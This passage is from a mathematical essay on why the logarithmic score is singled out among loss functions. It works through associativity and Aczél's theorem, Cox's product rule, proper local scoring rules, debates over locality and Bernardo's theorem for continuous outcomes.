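*The associativity equation revisited* (1989) replaces strict increase with cancellation, which means that combining two different values with the same third value never gives the same result. For a continuous associative operation, the two conditions are equivalent. Continuity and cancellation make x ∘ y either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in x. If it were decreasing, (x ∘ y) ∘ z would rise with x because the order is reversed twice, while x ∘ (y ∘ z) would fall, which contradicts associativity.

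### Operations that are not addition in disguise

Strict increase means that a larger loss in January always gives a larger total for the quarter if the other months' losses stay the same. A cautious user who keeps only the largest loss violates this condition. Taking the larger of two numbers is continuous and associative, but no rescaling φ turns it into addition. Combining x with itself gives x, so φ(x) would have to equal 2φ(x), and φ would be zero everywhere. If only the largest loss counts, Model B ties with a model that gave all three outcomes a probability of 0.2.

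Marichal describes the other operations that become possible if we require only that the total never falls when one of its parts rises. One adds losses up to a cap. With a cap of 2, the log losses of Model A (2.08) and Model B (2.34) both become 2, so the models tie. Another takes the median of x, y and a fixed number such as 1. Once the record contains one loss below 1 and one above, the total is 1 and no later observation can change it. A hybrid might add small losses up to at most 1 until a loss above 1 occurs, and from then on count only the largest loss.

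Continuity excludes a different kind of rule, in which the whole-number part of a loss counts gross errors and the fractional part records minor ones. The rule, written ∘, adds the whole parts of two losses and combines their fractional parts t and s into t + s − ts, which always stays below 1. This operation is associative and strictly increasing. Two losses of 0.5 combine to 0.75 and three to 0.875, and no number of them ever reaches 1. No increasing function φ can therefore turn ∘ into addition. Since 0 ∘ 0 = 0, φ(0) would be zero, so φ(0.5) would be positive and the sum of enough copies of it would exceed φ(1), even though the combined loss is still below 1. The theorem does not apply to ∘ because the operation is discontinuous. For example, 0.999 ∘ 0.5 is 0.9995, but 1 ∘ 0.5 is 1.5.

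Assuming continuity therefore means denying that gross errors take absolute priority over minor ones. That is a substantive judgement, and someone who thinks that no number of mediocre forecasts is as bad as one outrageous forecast would reject it. *Foundations of Inference* (Knuth and Skilling, 2010) derives addition from order and associativity without continuity, but only for finite systems, where the priority rule is not a counterexample. If only finitely many losses can ever occur, we can give each gross error a value greater than the total for all the minor ones, and then add the values.

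### From grouping to the likelihood

To bring in the chain rule, let s(p) be a local score that is continuous and strictly monotonic. As before, we can treat two events with probabilities p and q (the second given the first) as two observations with scores s(p) and s(q), or as one observation with probability pq. If this makes no difference, then

s(pq) = s(p) ∘ s(q).

By Aczél's theorem some φ turns ∘ into addition, so φ(s(pq)) = φ(s(p)) + φ(s(q)). This is the equation for an additive loss, with φ(s(p)) in place of f(p), and its monotone solutions are

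φ(s(p)) = −c log p.

The rescaled score is the log loss, but s can be any continuous, strictly monotonic function of log p. The table gives five examples of s, each with its matching operation and the totals for the two models in the running example.

| Score for one outcome | How scores combine | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (likelihood) | xy | 0.125 | 0.096 | higher |
| log p (log-likelihood) | x + y | −2.08 | −2.34 | higher |
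| 1/p (exponentiated log loss) | xy | 8.00 | 10.42 | lower |
| 1 − p | x + y − xy | 0.875 | 0.904 | lower |
| √(−log p) | √(x² + y²) | 1.44 | 1.53 | lower |

Model A does better on every row. The total for a data set is always s applied to the likelihood, so users of different scores will agree on which of two models did better on that data set, although they may disagree about how much better.

This result requires the chain rule as well as associativity. Adding the losses 1 − p is associative, but it gives B a lower total than A, 1.4 against 1.5. The chain rule excludes this total because scoring the three events as one gives 0.875 for A and 0.904 for B. Anyone who uses 1 − p as a loss must instead combine losses x and y by x + y − xy. Every continuous, strictly monotonic score s has a suitable operation, which converts the scores back to probabilities, multiplies them and converts the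 product into a score. The requirement therefore allows every such score and excludes only combination rules that disagree with the likelihood.

The equation must also hold for a wide enough range of probabilities. In *What to do until (and when) the functional equationist arrives*, Aczél (1998) warns that Cauchy's equation has extra solutions when it holds only on a restricted range. One of Aczél's examples is the function that equals u + 5 for u between 2 and 3, and u + 10 for u between 4 and 6. Similarly, if models only ever gave single outcomes probabilities between 0.05 and 0.135, we could add 5 to the log loss of each single outcome and 10 to that of each pair, and the loss of a pair would still equal the sum of the losses of its two outcomes.

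A user might also score each outcome on one scale and report the total on another, for example by adding log losses and reporting the likelihood. Marichal and Teheux study a weaker condition that permits this. It requires that replacing one batch of data with another that has the same total leaves the total for the larger data set unchanged. Any continuous, strictly increasing function of a sum meets this condition.

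A uniqueness theorem for Bayesian models shows how easily one can assume a logarithmic scale without noticing. A Bayesian model averages its forecasts over possible values of an unknown parameter, with weights that it updates after each observation. The probability it gives to the whole data set is called its marginal likelihood. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) start from a loss l for each parameter value and each observation. They apply a decreasing function g to the loss, average g(l) over the parameter values, take the logarithm and add up the results. They prove that the total is independent of the order and grouping of the data only if g(l) = exp(−wl) for some positive constant w. When the model is certain of the parameter, the condition reduces to g(l₁ + l₂) = g(l₁) g(l₂), which is Cauchy's equation for log g. With the log loss and w = 1,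 the total is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. But the definition of the total already included the logarithm. Multiplying the averages of g(l) instead would give the marginal likelihood itself, which does not depend on the grouping either.

### Averages and the linearity step

The linearity step, which requires plain sums or averages, does not affect which of two models scores better on one data set. It matters when we average scores over possible outcomes, as we do to compute an expected score.

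Suppose a question has two answers with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a forecaster gives the first answer probability q. The expected likelihood is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is largest at q = 1. The expected log-likelihood is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q). Its slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, so honesty is best. The table also includes the expected value of the exponentiated loss, 1/p.

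| Report q | Expected likelihood (higher is better) | Expected log-likelihood (higher is better) | Expected exponentiated loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | −0.632 | 1.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.611 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.765 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 0.70 | minus infinity | infinite |

The expected likelihood rewards overconfidence, like the linear loss, because the two differ only in sign. The expected exponentiated loss rewards too much caution, since its best report is about 0.604. Yet all three scores rank any two models identically on any observed data set.

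Even someone who only wants to rank forecasters by likelihood has a good reason to use the log scale. Take 100 independent questions, each with two possible answers, the likelier of which has probability 0.7. A bold forecaster always gives the likelier answer probability 1, and an honest one always gives it 0.7. The expected likelihood is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, for the bold forecaster and 0.58¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁴, for the honest one. But the bold forecaster's likelihood is zero unless the likelier answer occurs all 100 times, which has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. In every other case the honest forecaster has the higher likelihood. Expected likelihood is therefore a very poor predictor of which forecaster will have the higher likelihood. Expected log-likelihood is a good predictor over a long record, because the average log-likelihood per question settles close to its expected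 value.

Plain averages of likelihoods can also make the comparison between models depend on grouping again. Suppose one model has a likelihood of 0.1 on each of two data sets, and another has 0.3 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The second model has the higher average (0.155 versus 0.1), but the first has the higher likelihood on the pooled data (0.01 versus 0.003). Average log-likelihoods cannot conflict with the pooled result, because they are the pooled log-likelihood divided by the number of data sets.

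Fong and Holmes prove a similar result about cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. For each size of the held-out part, from one observation to all of them, they average the log score per held-out observation over all possible splits. The sum of these averages is exactly the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For example, if a coin lands heads, heads, tails, a model that initially considers every bias equally likely gives the sequence probability 1/12. The average log scores with three, two and one observations held out are −0.693, −0.868 and −0.924, and their sum is −2.485, the logarithm of 1/12. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 1/2, 4/9 and 5/12, whose product is 0.093 rather than 1/12, which is about 0.083.

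None of this shows that linearity follows from grouping. Someone who prefers the likelihood can keep it and use its geometric mean, which orders reports exactly as the expected log-likelihood does. The linearity step therefore settles the scale and the type of average together. Propriety doesn't determine the scale independently either, because its definition compares plain averages of scores. Requiring that past results not influence the next report isn't enough either. Someone who maximizes expected likelihood over independent questions meets this requirement, because the likelihood so far multiplies every possible result by the same factor. They still exaggerate on each question.

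The plain average of the log loss may also be the wrong quantity for some purposes. In a contest with a single prize, entrants care about their chance of finishing first, and against many rivals a bold forecast may improve that chance. *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) recommends choosing a score that suits the application, and treats the log score as the usual generic choice when no such score is available. I think this is about right for the linearity step too. The long-run argument makes linearity a sensible default, but a user with a definite purpose can have good reason to depart from it.

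### Cox's product rule

The chain rule is a premise of the argument about scores, and the physicist Richard Cox derived it from the associativity equation. Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, starts with degrees of belief on an unspecified scale. He assumes that the belief in "a and b" is some function F of the belief in a and the belief in b given a. Since "(a and b) and c" means the same as "a and (b and c)", F must be associative. Assuming that F is also differentiable, Cox shows that the beliefs can be rescaled to obey the chain rule.

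As with scores, the equation does not determine the scale. Cox compares this to measuring the steepness of a stairway by either its angle or its ratio of rise to run. Cox's second assumption, that the belief in a statement determines the belief in its negation, narrows the choice. It implies that the beliefs in a statement and its negation, each raised to some power r, add up to 1, and Cox sets r to 1 by convention. Knuth and Skilling instead start by choosing a scale on which the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add, which leaves multiplication as the only way to chain probabilities together. For scores, averaging over possible outcomes similarly helps fix the scale, because it is a second operation whose result depends on the scale used.

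Cox's argument needs some of the same conditions to rule out unwanted solutions. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) presents Cox's proof and discards the solution F(x, y) = x as useless for inference. The corresponding total for scores would count only the first observation. Joseph Halpern raises a more serious difficulty in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. Cox's assumptions establish associativity only for combinations of beliefs that actually occur, so requiring it for all numbers between 0 and 1 is an extra assumption. This objection is weaker against the derivation for scores, because three successive forecasts can have any three probabilities. But it applies again if forecasters may use only a fixed list of probabilities, such as multiples of 10%.

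*An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (Heckerman, 2013) applies the equation to changes in belief, an approach close to Good's weight of evidence. Heckerman assumes that the prior belief in a hypothesis and the size of an update together determine the new belief, and that the updates from two pieces of evidence determine the update from both. The result must not depend on how the evidence is grouped, so by Aczél's theorem updates add on some scale. Heckerman then considers two pieces of evidence that are independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and requires that the first not affect the update from the second. The update must then be a monotonic function of the same ratio of probabilities as in Good's derivation. The logarithm follows only if the weights themselves must add, as Good also requires.

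## Scores that depend only on the probability of what happened

The derivations so far start from a rule for combining the losses of several questions. Another classical derivation considers a single question with at least three possible outcomes and assumes only that the loss is local and proper. Only the log loss meets both conditions, up to scale and an added constant.

This theorem grew out of attempts to get forecasters to report honestly. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. McCarthy also described all proper losses. The expected loss of a fixed report is a linear function of the true probabilities. An honest forecaster always gets the lowest of these linear functions, so the expected loss under honesty is concave. Conversely, every concave function generates a proper loss. For example, entropy generates the log loss, and 1 minus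 the sum of the squared probabilities generates the quadratic loss. According to *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012), McCarthy stated this result and Hendrickson and Buehler formally proved it in 1971. The result does not require losses to be local, so it leaves a huge choice of losses.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted students to state how probable they thought each answer to a test question was. For questions with two answers, they gave a method for generating a "virtually inexhaustible" number of proper scores. For questions with more than two, they assumed that the score was local and differentiable, which left only the logarithm. They were not pleased with this result because the log score is unbounded, and asked, as quoted by McCutcheon, "how can one give a student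 a score of minus infinity?"

Pfanzagl and Aczel (1967) treated subjective probability and information together in *Remarks on the Measurement of Subjective Probability and Information*, which later papers on the inequality that defines a proper local score cite. Leonard Savage's 1971 theory of subjective probability also relied on proper scores. One of his results shows that a condition other than locality can select a different score. According to *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Savage showed that for yes-or-no questions only the quadratic score makes the expected penalty for reporting r when the truth is p equal to the penalty for reporting p when the truth is r. José Bernardo extended the theorem about local scores to probability densities in 1979.

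### Why honesty leads to the logarithm

The loss is f(q) when the forecast gave probability q to what happened, and we assume that f has a derivative f′. A forecaster believes the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, all above zero.

1. Suppose the forecaster reports these probabilities but moves a small amount ε from the second outcome to the first. The expected loss changes by about ε[p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂)].
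2. If the bracket were not zero, moving probability in one direction or the other would lower the expected loss. Propriety therefore requires p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂).
3. The other outcomes can take up whatever probability remains, so p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. Two larger numbers, such as 0.6 and 0.9, cannot be the probabilities of two outcomes of the same question, but we can compare each of them with 0.05. The product x f′(x) therefore has the same value for every x between 0 and 1. Call this value −c.
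4. Since f′(x) = −c/x, it follows that f(x) = −c log x + b.

It remains to check that this loss is proper. Reporting q instead of p raises the expected loss by

c Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is c times the relative entropy, the expected extra log loss from using the wrong forecast. Since log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, relative entropy is at least Σ p(y)(1 − q(y)/p(y)) = 0, and it is zero only if q = p. The loss is therefore strictly proper if c is positive. If c is negative, honesty is the worst policy, and if c is zero, every report has the same loss.

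The local loss f(q) = (1 − q)² fails the condition in step 2, so it can reward a dishonest forecast. For a forecaster who believes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the values of x f′(x) are −0.48, −0.42 and −0.18, so moving probability from the third outcome to the first lowers the expected loss. The best report is (2/3, 1/3, 0), which rules out an outcome the forecaster believes has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected loss is 0.300, compared with 0.324 for the honest report. The usual quadratic loss prevents this by adding the squares of the probabilities given to the outcomes that did not occur, which makes it proper but also non-local.

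### The plain average again

The proof uses the linearity step at the start, where it takes the expected loss to be the probability-weighted average of the losses. If the forecaster instead maximizes the average of some function u of the score, the theorem applies to u(score), so u(score) must be logarithmic rather than the score itself.

*Some Comparisons* reports the corresponding recipe, which it credits to Robert Winkler. If T is a proper score and u has an inverse, then u⁻¹(T) is proper for a forecaster with utility u. For example, suppose a forecaster values money by its logarithm and is paid q dollars, where q is the probability they gave to what happened. Their expected utility is the expected log score, so they do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. The payment is local and proper for this forecaster, but it isn't logarithmic.

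A mismatch between score and utility can distort a forecaster's reports. Suppose a risk-averse forecaster is scored with the log score and values a score of s at −exp(−s). They minimize the expected value of 1/q, so their best report is proportional to the square roots of the probabilities they believe. With beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, they report 0.604 for the more likely outcome, as in the earlier example of the exponentiated loss. *Some Comparisons* cites a larger distortion, in which a forecaster with a quadratic utility function and a quadratic score believes 0.9 and reports about 0.64. But in the paper's own calculations, the distortion is minor in many situations, and under exponential utility the log score is often the least affected of the three common scores.

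### Removing the derivative

The definition of an honest score does not assume that f has a derivative. McCutcheon proves the theorem without this assumption, for a strictly decreasing loss, and presents the proof as an improvement on the 1966 result. But Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, had already stated that propriety for a single fixed number of outcomes above two is enough, "without regularity conditions". The survey cites a 1972 paper by Fischer and Aczél's 1975 book with Zoltán Daróczy for this result.

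A short argument shows that even the assumption of a decreasing loss is unnecessary. Choose two intervals of the same length ε, one from x to x + ε and the other from z to z + ε, with x + z + ε less than 1. Let D(x) = f(x) − f(x + ε) be the fall in the loss over the first interval, and define D(z) in the same way. Now consider two forecasters who agree about every outcome except the first two. One believes these have probabilities x and z + ε, and the other believes x + ε and z. Under a proper loss, neither expects to gain by giving the other's report, so

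x D(x) ≤ (z + ε) D(z) and z D(z) ≤ (x + ε) D(x).

Multiplying the first inequality by z and the second by z + ε gives

xz D(x) ≤ (x + ε)(z + ε) D(x).

This is possible only if D(x) is zero or positive, so a higher probability for what happened never gives a higher loss. Propriety excludes erratic solutions such as the prime-factor loss, which we had to exclude with an extra condition in the derivation from the chain rule.

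Lebesgue proved that a monotone function has a derivative almost everywhere, so we can find a point z, as close to zero as we like, where f has a derivative. As ε shrinks, the two inequalities make x D(x)/ε approach the same limit as z D(z)/ε, for every x below 1 − z. Intervals that end at x and z give the same result from the other side. The derivative therefore exists at every x, and x f′(x) is constant, as before. McCutcheon's longer proof avoids Lebesgue's theorem by adding up the falls over many small intervals.

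### Two outcomes are not enough

In both versions of the proof, the third outcome lets us vary two probabilities independently. With only two outcomes, choosing x fixes the other probability at 1 − x, and the condition for an optimum becomes

x f′(x) = (1 − x) f′(1 − x).

This means only that x f′(x) is symmetric about 1/2. Any positive function w with w(x) = w(1 − x) gives a strictly proper loss if we set f′(x) = −w(x)/x. Suppose the forecaster believes p and reports q. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is then w(q)(q − p)/[q(1 − q)], which is negative when q < p and positive when q > p. The table gives w for three familiar losses.

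| Loss on a yes-or-no question | x = 0.1 | x = 0.3 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.7 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, −log x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic, (1 − x)² | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Spherical, −x/√(x² + (1 − x)²) | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Each row is symmetric, but only the first is constant. A proper loss for two outcomes need not be continuous. McCutcheon's example takes the quadratic loss (1 − x)², where x is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and adds 3 if x is below 1/3, 1 if x is from 1/3 to 2/3, and nothing if x is higher. For a forecaster who believes p, the expected addition is 3p for a report below 1/3, 1 for a report from 1/3 to 2/3, and 3(1 − p) for a report above 2/3. An honest report always falls in a range where this addition is smallest, and the expected quadratic loss is smallest only when the report equals p, so honesty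 minimizes the total.

Locality and propriety therefore give no reason to prefer the log loss for a model that answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain. The theorem applies to such a model only if its user wants the same function f to work for questions with more outcomes.

The gap matters for *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, whose Theorem 6 derives the log score from locality, strict propriety and "aggregation coherence". The last axiom requires the score for an outcome to equal the score for its broader category plus the score for the outcome within that category. As noted in the discussion of additive losses, the first step of the proof wrongly derives s′(t) = c/t from the case of two outcomes. Here s(t) is the score for a probability of t.

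The second step alone is enough to derive the logarithm. If we group the last two of three outcomes, with probability r for the group and conditional probability t for the second outcome within it, aggregation coherence gives s(rt) = s(r) + s(t), up to a constant. This is the same equation as for additive losses, so a continuous s must be logarithmic, and strict propriety determines its sign.

The local quadratic score −(1 − t)² passes the first step of the proof but fails the second. With probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the second outcome scores −0.49 directly. Scoring the group of the last two outcomes at 0.5, and then the second outcome at 0.6 within that group, gives −0.25 − 0.16 = −0.41. Adding a constant cannot fix this because the discrepancy changes with the probabilities. It is −0.08 here, but −0.0625 when the group's probability and the outcome's probability within the group are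 both 1/2.

Using three outcomes in the first step also repairs the proof, but it makes aggregation coherence redundant. Grouping some outcomes while leaving at least one outside the group requires at least three outcomes, and locality and strict propriety already give the logarithm in that case. The paper presents aggregation coherence as what sets its result apart from other families of proper local scores, but no such families exist with three or more outcomes. The axiom is more useful as a replacement for locality, because a loss that adds up however we split a question must be local.

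### A different scale for each input

So far the loss has used the same function f for every outcome. If we let each outcome have its own function, the same proof shows that x f′(x) still has one value throughout. The possible losses, as Dawid and colleagues and Aczél both state, are then

a(y) − c log q(y),

with an added amount a(y) that may vary with the outcome and a scale c that may not. It might seem reasonable to multiply the loss by four whenever a storm occurs, since storms matter most. But if the forecaster believes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the third outcome is a storm, the best report is then proportional to (0.6, 0.3, 0.4). The forecaster would give the storm a probability of 31% instead of 10%.

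The scale can vary between inputs, however. For a conditional model, the loss

−c(x₁) log p(y₁|x₁) − … − c(xₙ) log p(yₙ|xₙ)

is local and strictly proper for any positive function c(x). Raising the probability of a storm takes probability away from other outcomes for the same input, so different scales for different outcomes distort the report. But the chance of rain after a cloudy morning takes nothing from the chance of rain after a clear one. Each input poses a separate question, and multiplying all the losses for one question by the same positive number doesn't change its best answer.

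Giving the inputs different scales changes how imperfect models compare. In the running example, when the scales are equal, Model A has a total loss of 2.08 and Model B has 2.34, so A wins. If the third input has half the scale of the other two, the totals are 1.73 and 1.54, and B wins.

The scales also affect which model fits best when no available model is right. Suppose cloudy and clear mornings are equally common, and rain follows cloudy mornings with probability 0.8 and clear ones with probability 0.4, but the model must give rain the same probability every day. With equal scales, the best-fitting probability is 0.6. If cloudy mornings have three times the scale of clear ones, it is 0.7.

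Additivity along the chain rule removes this freedom. Suppose the input x is Friday's weather map, a is Saturday's weather and b is Sunday's. Scoring the weekend as one question gives −c(x) log p(a|x) − c(x) log p(b|x, a). Scoring the days in turn gives

−c(x) log p(a|x) − c(x, a) log p(b|x, a),

because Saturday's weather has become part of the input for Sunday. The two agree only if c(x, a) = c(x), apart from the trivial case in which Sunday's weather was certain. A follow-up question therefore has the same scale as the question it follows. If the inputs are themselves outcomes of an earlier question, such as whether the morning will be cloudy or clear, they all inherit its scale.

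Some inputs are never forecast. For example, an experimenter may choose a dose and ask a model how the patient will respond. Additivity over independent questions still requires the scale to be the same for every input. Suppose we score two patients, with doses x and x′, as one question whose scale is c(x, x′). The joint loss is c(x, x′) times the sum of the two log losses. By additivity, it must equal c(x) times the first log loss plus c(x′) times the second, whatever the two probabilities are, so all three scales are equal.

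Someone who cares more about some inputs than others can reject this conclusion and still keep locality and propriety. However, their score for two patients then won't depend only on the joint probability the model gave to the two responses.

### Should the other probabilities count?

The theorem is only as persuasive as its assumption of locality. McCutcheon's best argument for locality uses an experiment with a coin and a die, either of which may be biased. We toss the coin and, if it lands tails, roll the die and note whether it shows a six. The three outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy's forecast is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Beatrice's is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). They agree about the coin, but Amy thinks the die has a 1/3 chance of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks 1/2.

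The coin lands heads. Amy's quadratic loss is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14, and Beatrice's is 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.135. Amy's loss is higher only because of the probabilities she assigned to a die that nobody rolled. Under the log loss, both score 0.357 because both gave heads a probability of 0.7.

A defender of the quadratic loss can explain the difference of 0.005 by pointing to the sum of the squared probabilities, which is part of the loss whatever happens and is higher for a more definite forecast. The sum is 0.54 for Amy and 0.535 for Beatrice. If Amy's probabilities for both the coin and the die are right, she can expect to more than make up the difference when the die is rolled, and her expected loss is 0.005 lower than Beatrice's. This is a good reason to include the sum if the aim is to encourage honesty, but a poor one if the aim is to judge which of the two forecasts was better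 on the evidence of one coin toss.

Another reply is to apply the quadratic loss in stages, scoring the coin first and the die only if someone rolls it. Amy and Beatrice then tie after heads, and the loss is still strictly proper, although it is neither local nor logarithmic. The example therefore establishes locality only if we also assume that the loss may depend only on the forecast and the outcome, not on the order of events. McCutcheon relies on this assumption when choosing an experiment to fit the three probabilities. The assumption is natural for a question such as "rain, snow or dry?", which has no built-in order.

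McCutcheon also argues that accuracy should agree with confirmation. For someone who is unsure which of several lists of probabilities is right, an outcome supports each list in proportion to the probability the list gave that outcome. If the better-supported list must always count as more accurate, the loss can depend only on that probability. A referee objected that this does not cover a list the person has already ruled out, because no evidence can support it. McCutcheon replies that a loss depends only on the forecast and the outcome, not on anyone's prior opinions, so what holds for the lists the person still considers possible must hold for all of them. The reply is fair, but the argument will not persuade people who see no need for accuracy and confirmation to agree. The economist Reinhard Selten, for example, acknowledged the log score's close connection with maximum likelihood and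 still advised against using it.

Without locality, a forecaster can give the right answer a higher probability and get a worse score. If the first of three answers is right, a student who reported (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a quadratic loss of 0.5, and one who reported (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) has a loss of about 0.454. *Some Comparisons* predicts that students will find such results unfair. It also gives rank correlations between the log and quadratic scores, where 1 means identical rankings. In five years of a Stanford exam, 1,030 students assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each of 15 questions. The correlation was between 0.906 and 0.999 for single questions and 0.991 for the whole exam. In an older experiment, in which 72 people forecast stock prices, it was between 0.768 and 0.938 over ten sessions. Locality seems to make little difference to rankings over a long exam, but it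 can matter a good deal over a few questions.

The philosopher James Joyce proposed a condition that rules out local losses: if two different forecasts have the same loss, the forecast halfway between them must have a lower one. Beatrice's forecast is halfway between Amy's and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so after heads it should do better than both, as it does under the quadratic loss. To support the condition, Joyce imagines a person who gives a probability of 0.1 to drawing the black ball from an urn that also holds nine white balls. The black ball is then drawn. Joyce says the person should not take a pill that will raise or lower this probability by 0.01 at random, because the possible harm outweighs the possible benefit.

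This pill also raises the average log loss, from 2.303 at 0.1 to 2.308 across 0.09 and 0.11. The log loss fails the condition only for pills that shift probability among outcomes that did not occur, which leave the loss unchanged. McCutcheon considers such pills harmless, because they move the forecast neither towards the truth nor away from it. The dispute over locality is about whether they are harmless, so the condition adds little independent evidence. Joyce later treated the condition as optional.

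Locality is harder to defend when some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, as with the two temperature forecasts concentrated on 20 and on 5 degrees. A supporter of locality can say, as with the die, that the observed temperature does not show how likely the other temperatures were. But the closer forecast would have been more useful to someone who had to plan around the temperature. Meteorologists have largely accepted this argument for quantities such as temperature. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the most popular score among meteorologists for numerical variables is the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome.

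### Probabilities that need not sum to one

The log loss can ignore the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen only because all the probabilities must sum to one. In *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy*, Pettigrew considers what happens without this requirement. Pettigrew is one of the philosophers who try to justify the laws of probability by arguing that if someone's credences (degrees of belief) break those laws, some other credences that obey them are more accurate whatever happens. This argument works with the quadratic loss but not with the local log loss, because a person who gives every possible outcome a credence of 1 always has a log loss of zero, the lowest possible.

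Pettigrew's remedy, the enhanced log score, adds the sum of all the credences to the log loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Dividing both by their sum of 1.5 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which obey the laws of probability.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Log loss if it rains | Log loss if it doesn't | Enhanced loss if it rains | Enhanced loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
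| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.511 | 1.605 | 2.011 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 1.511 | 1.916 |

The log loss is lower for the first pair whatever the weather, and the enhanced loss is lower for the second. For credences that sum to one, the enhanced loss is the log loss plus 1. A conditional model's probabilities sum to one by definition, so Pettigrew's objection doesn't affect the theorem about local scores. The objection does show that the log loss cannot justify requiring probabilities to sum to one.

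Pettigrew prefers the log loss to the quadratic loss for revising beliefs. Suppose someone believes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and learns that the third outcome is impossible. The standard rule keeps the ratio of the other two probabilities and gives (2/3, 1/3, 0). If the person instead chooses the new beliefs that minimize expected quadratic loss under the old ones, they split the spare 0.1 equally and get (0.65, 0.35, 0). Minimizing expected log loss gives the standard answer in the limit as the new third probability goes to zero. Pettigrew proves that, among strictly proper losses that score each credence separately and add the results, only the enhanced log score and its rescaled versions always agree with the standard rule and its extension to uncertain evidence.

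The same requirement has a practical drawback. Some models give only the relative sizes of probabilities, and turning these into probabilities means dividing by a total that may be hard to compute. The log loss can't be calculated without that total. Dawid and colleagues show that the same is true of every nontrivial proper score that depends only on the model's value for the outcome that occurred. They therefore relax locality and let the score also depend on the values for a few neighbouring outcomes. Some proper scores of this kind use only ratios of these values, so the total cancels.

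One of their examples is estimating the number of fish in a lake. Someone catches a fish at random, tags it, puts it back, and repeats this many times. Nobody knows how many fish were never caught, so the data cover only fish caught at least once. The number of catches per fish follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events) with the zeros missing, and fitting it by maximum likelihood requires a numerical search. A score that compares only neighbouring counts gives a simple formula instead. To estimate the average number of catches per fish in the lake, take all catches of fish that were caught more than once, including their first catches, and divide by the number of different fish caught. Suppose 100 catches bring up 80 different fish, 64 of them only once. The estimate is 36/80 = 0.45 catches per fish, which implies about 222 fish in the lake. Maximum likelihood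 gives about 215.

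## Bernardo's theorem for continuous outcomes

A temperature or a waiting time can take any value in a range, and a forecast usually gives each exact value a probability of zero. The log loss of that probability is always infinite, so it can't separate good forecasts from bad ones. Forecasters therefore use a probability density q, which is probability per unit of the outcome. For example, a density of 0.2 per degree around 21 degrees gives the interval from 20.95 to 21.05 a probability of about 0.02. A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through the density at the value that occurred. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that a smooth, strictly proper local score must again be logarithmic. A score that may also use the density's slope at that value need not be logarithmic.

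### Rewarding a scientist's report

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, looked for a way to choose between experiments. The standard advice is to assign a utility to each possible result and pick the experiment with the highest expected utility, but scientists seldom have a clear idea of what those utilities should be. Bernardo's solution is to treat the scientist's final report as the decision. Suppose the unknown quantity θ is the dose at which a drug reaches half its maximum effect. After the trial, the scientist reports a density q for θ and, once the true value is known, receives a utility u (higher is better).

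The utility must be strictly proper, so that the scientist does best by reporting what they believe. It must also be local. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, report Bernardo's reason, which is that we should judge a scientist's report only by how much probability it gave to a narrow range around the true value. A later essay with the same title as Bernardo's paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, finds locality reasonable but admits that it is harder to motivate than propriety. If the utility is also smooth, it has the form

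u = A log q(θ) + B(θ),

where A is a positive constant and B can be any function of the true value.

With this utility, an honest scientist's expected utility is −A times the entropy of their beliefs, plus the average of B under those beliefs. The expected gain from an experiment is therefore A times the expected fall in entropy. B drops out because the scientist's possible beliefs after the experiment, weighted by their probabilities, average to the beliefs held before it. Choosing the most informative experiment is a special case of maximizing expected utility.

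### The proof

The proof resembles the one for a finite list of outcomes, but the scientist now changes a whole density curve instead of moving probability between two outcomes.

1. Suppose the scientist believes a density p that is positive everywhere, and reports p + εh. The function h integrates to zero, so the report still integrates to one.
2. Write u′ for the derivative of the utility with respect to the reported density. As ε moves away from zero, the expected utility changes at the rate ∫ p(θ) u′(p(θ), θ) h(θ) dθ. Since honesty is best, this must be zero for every h.
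3. The product p(θ) u′(p(θ), θ) must therefore be the same at every θ. If it were larger near one value than near another, moving some density from the second to the first would raise the expected utility. Call the common value A.
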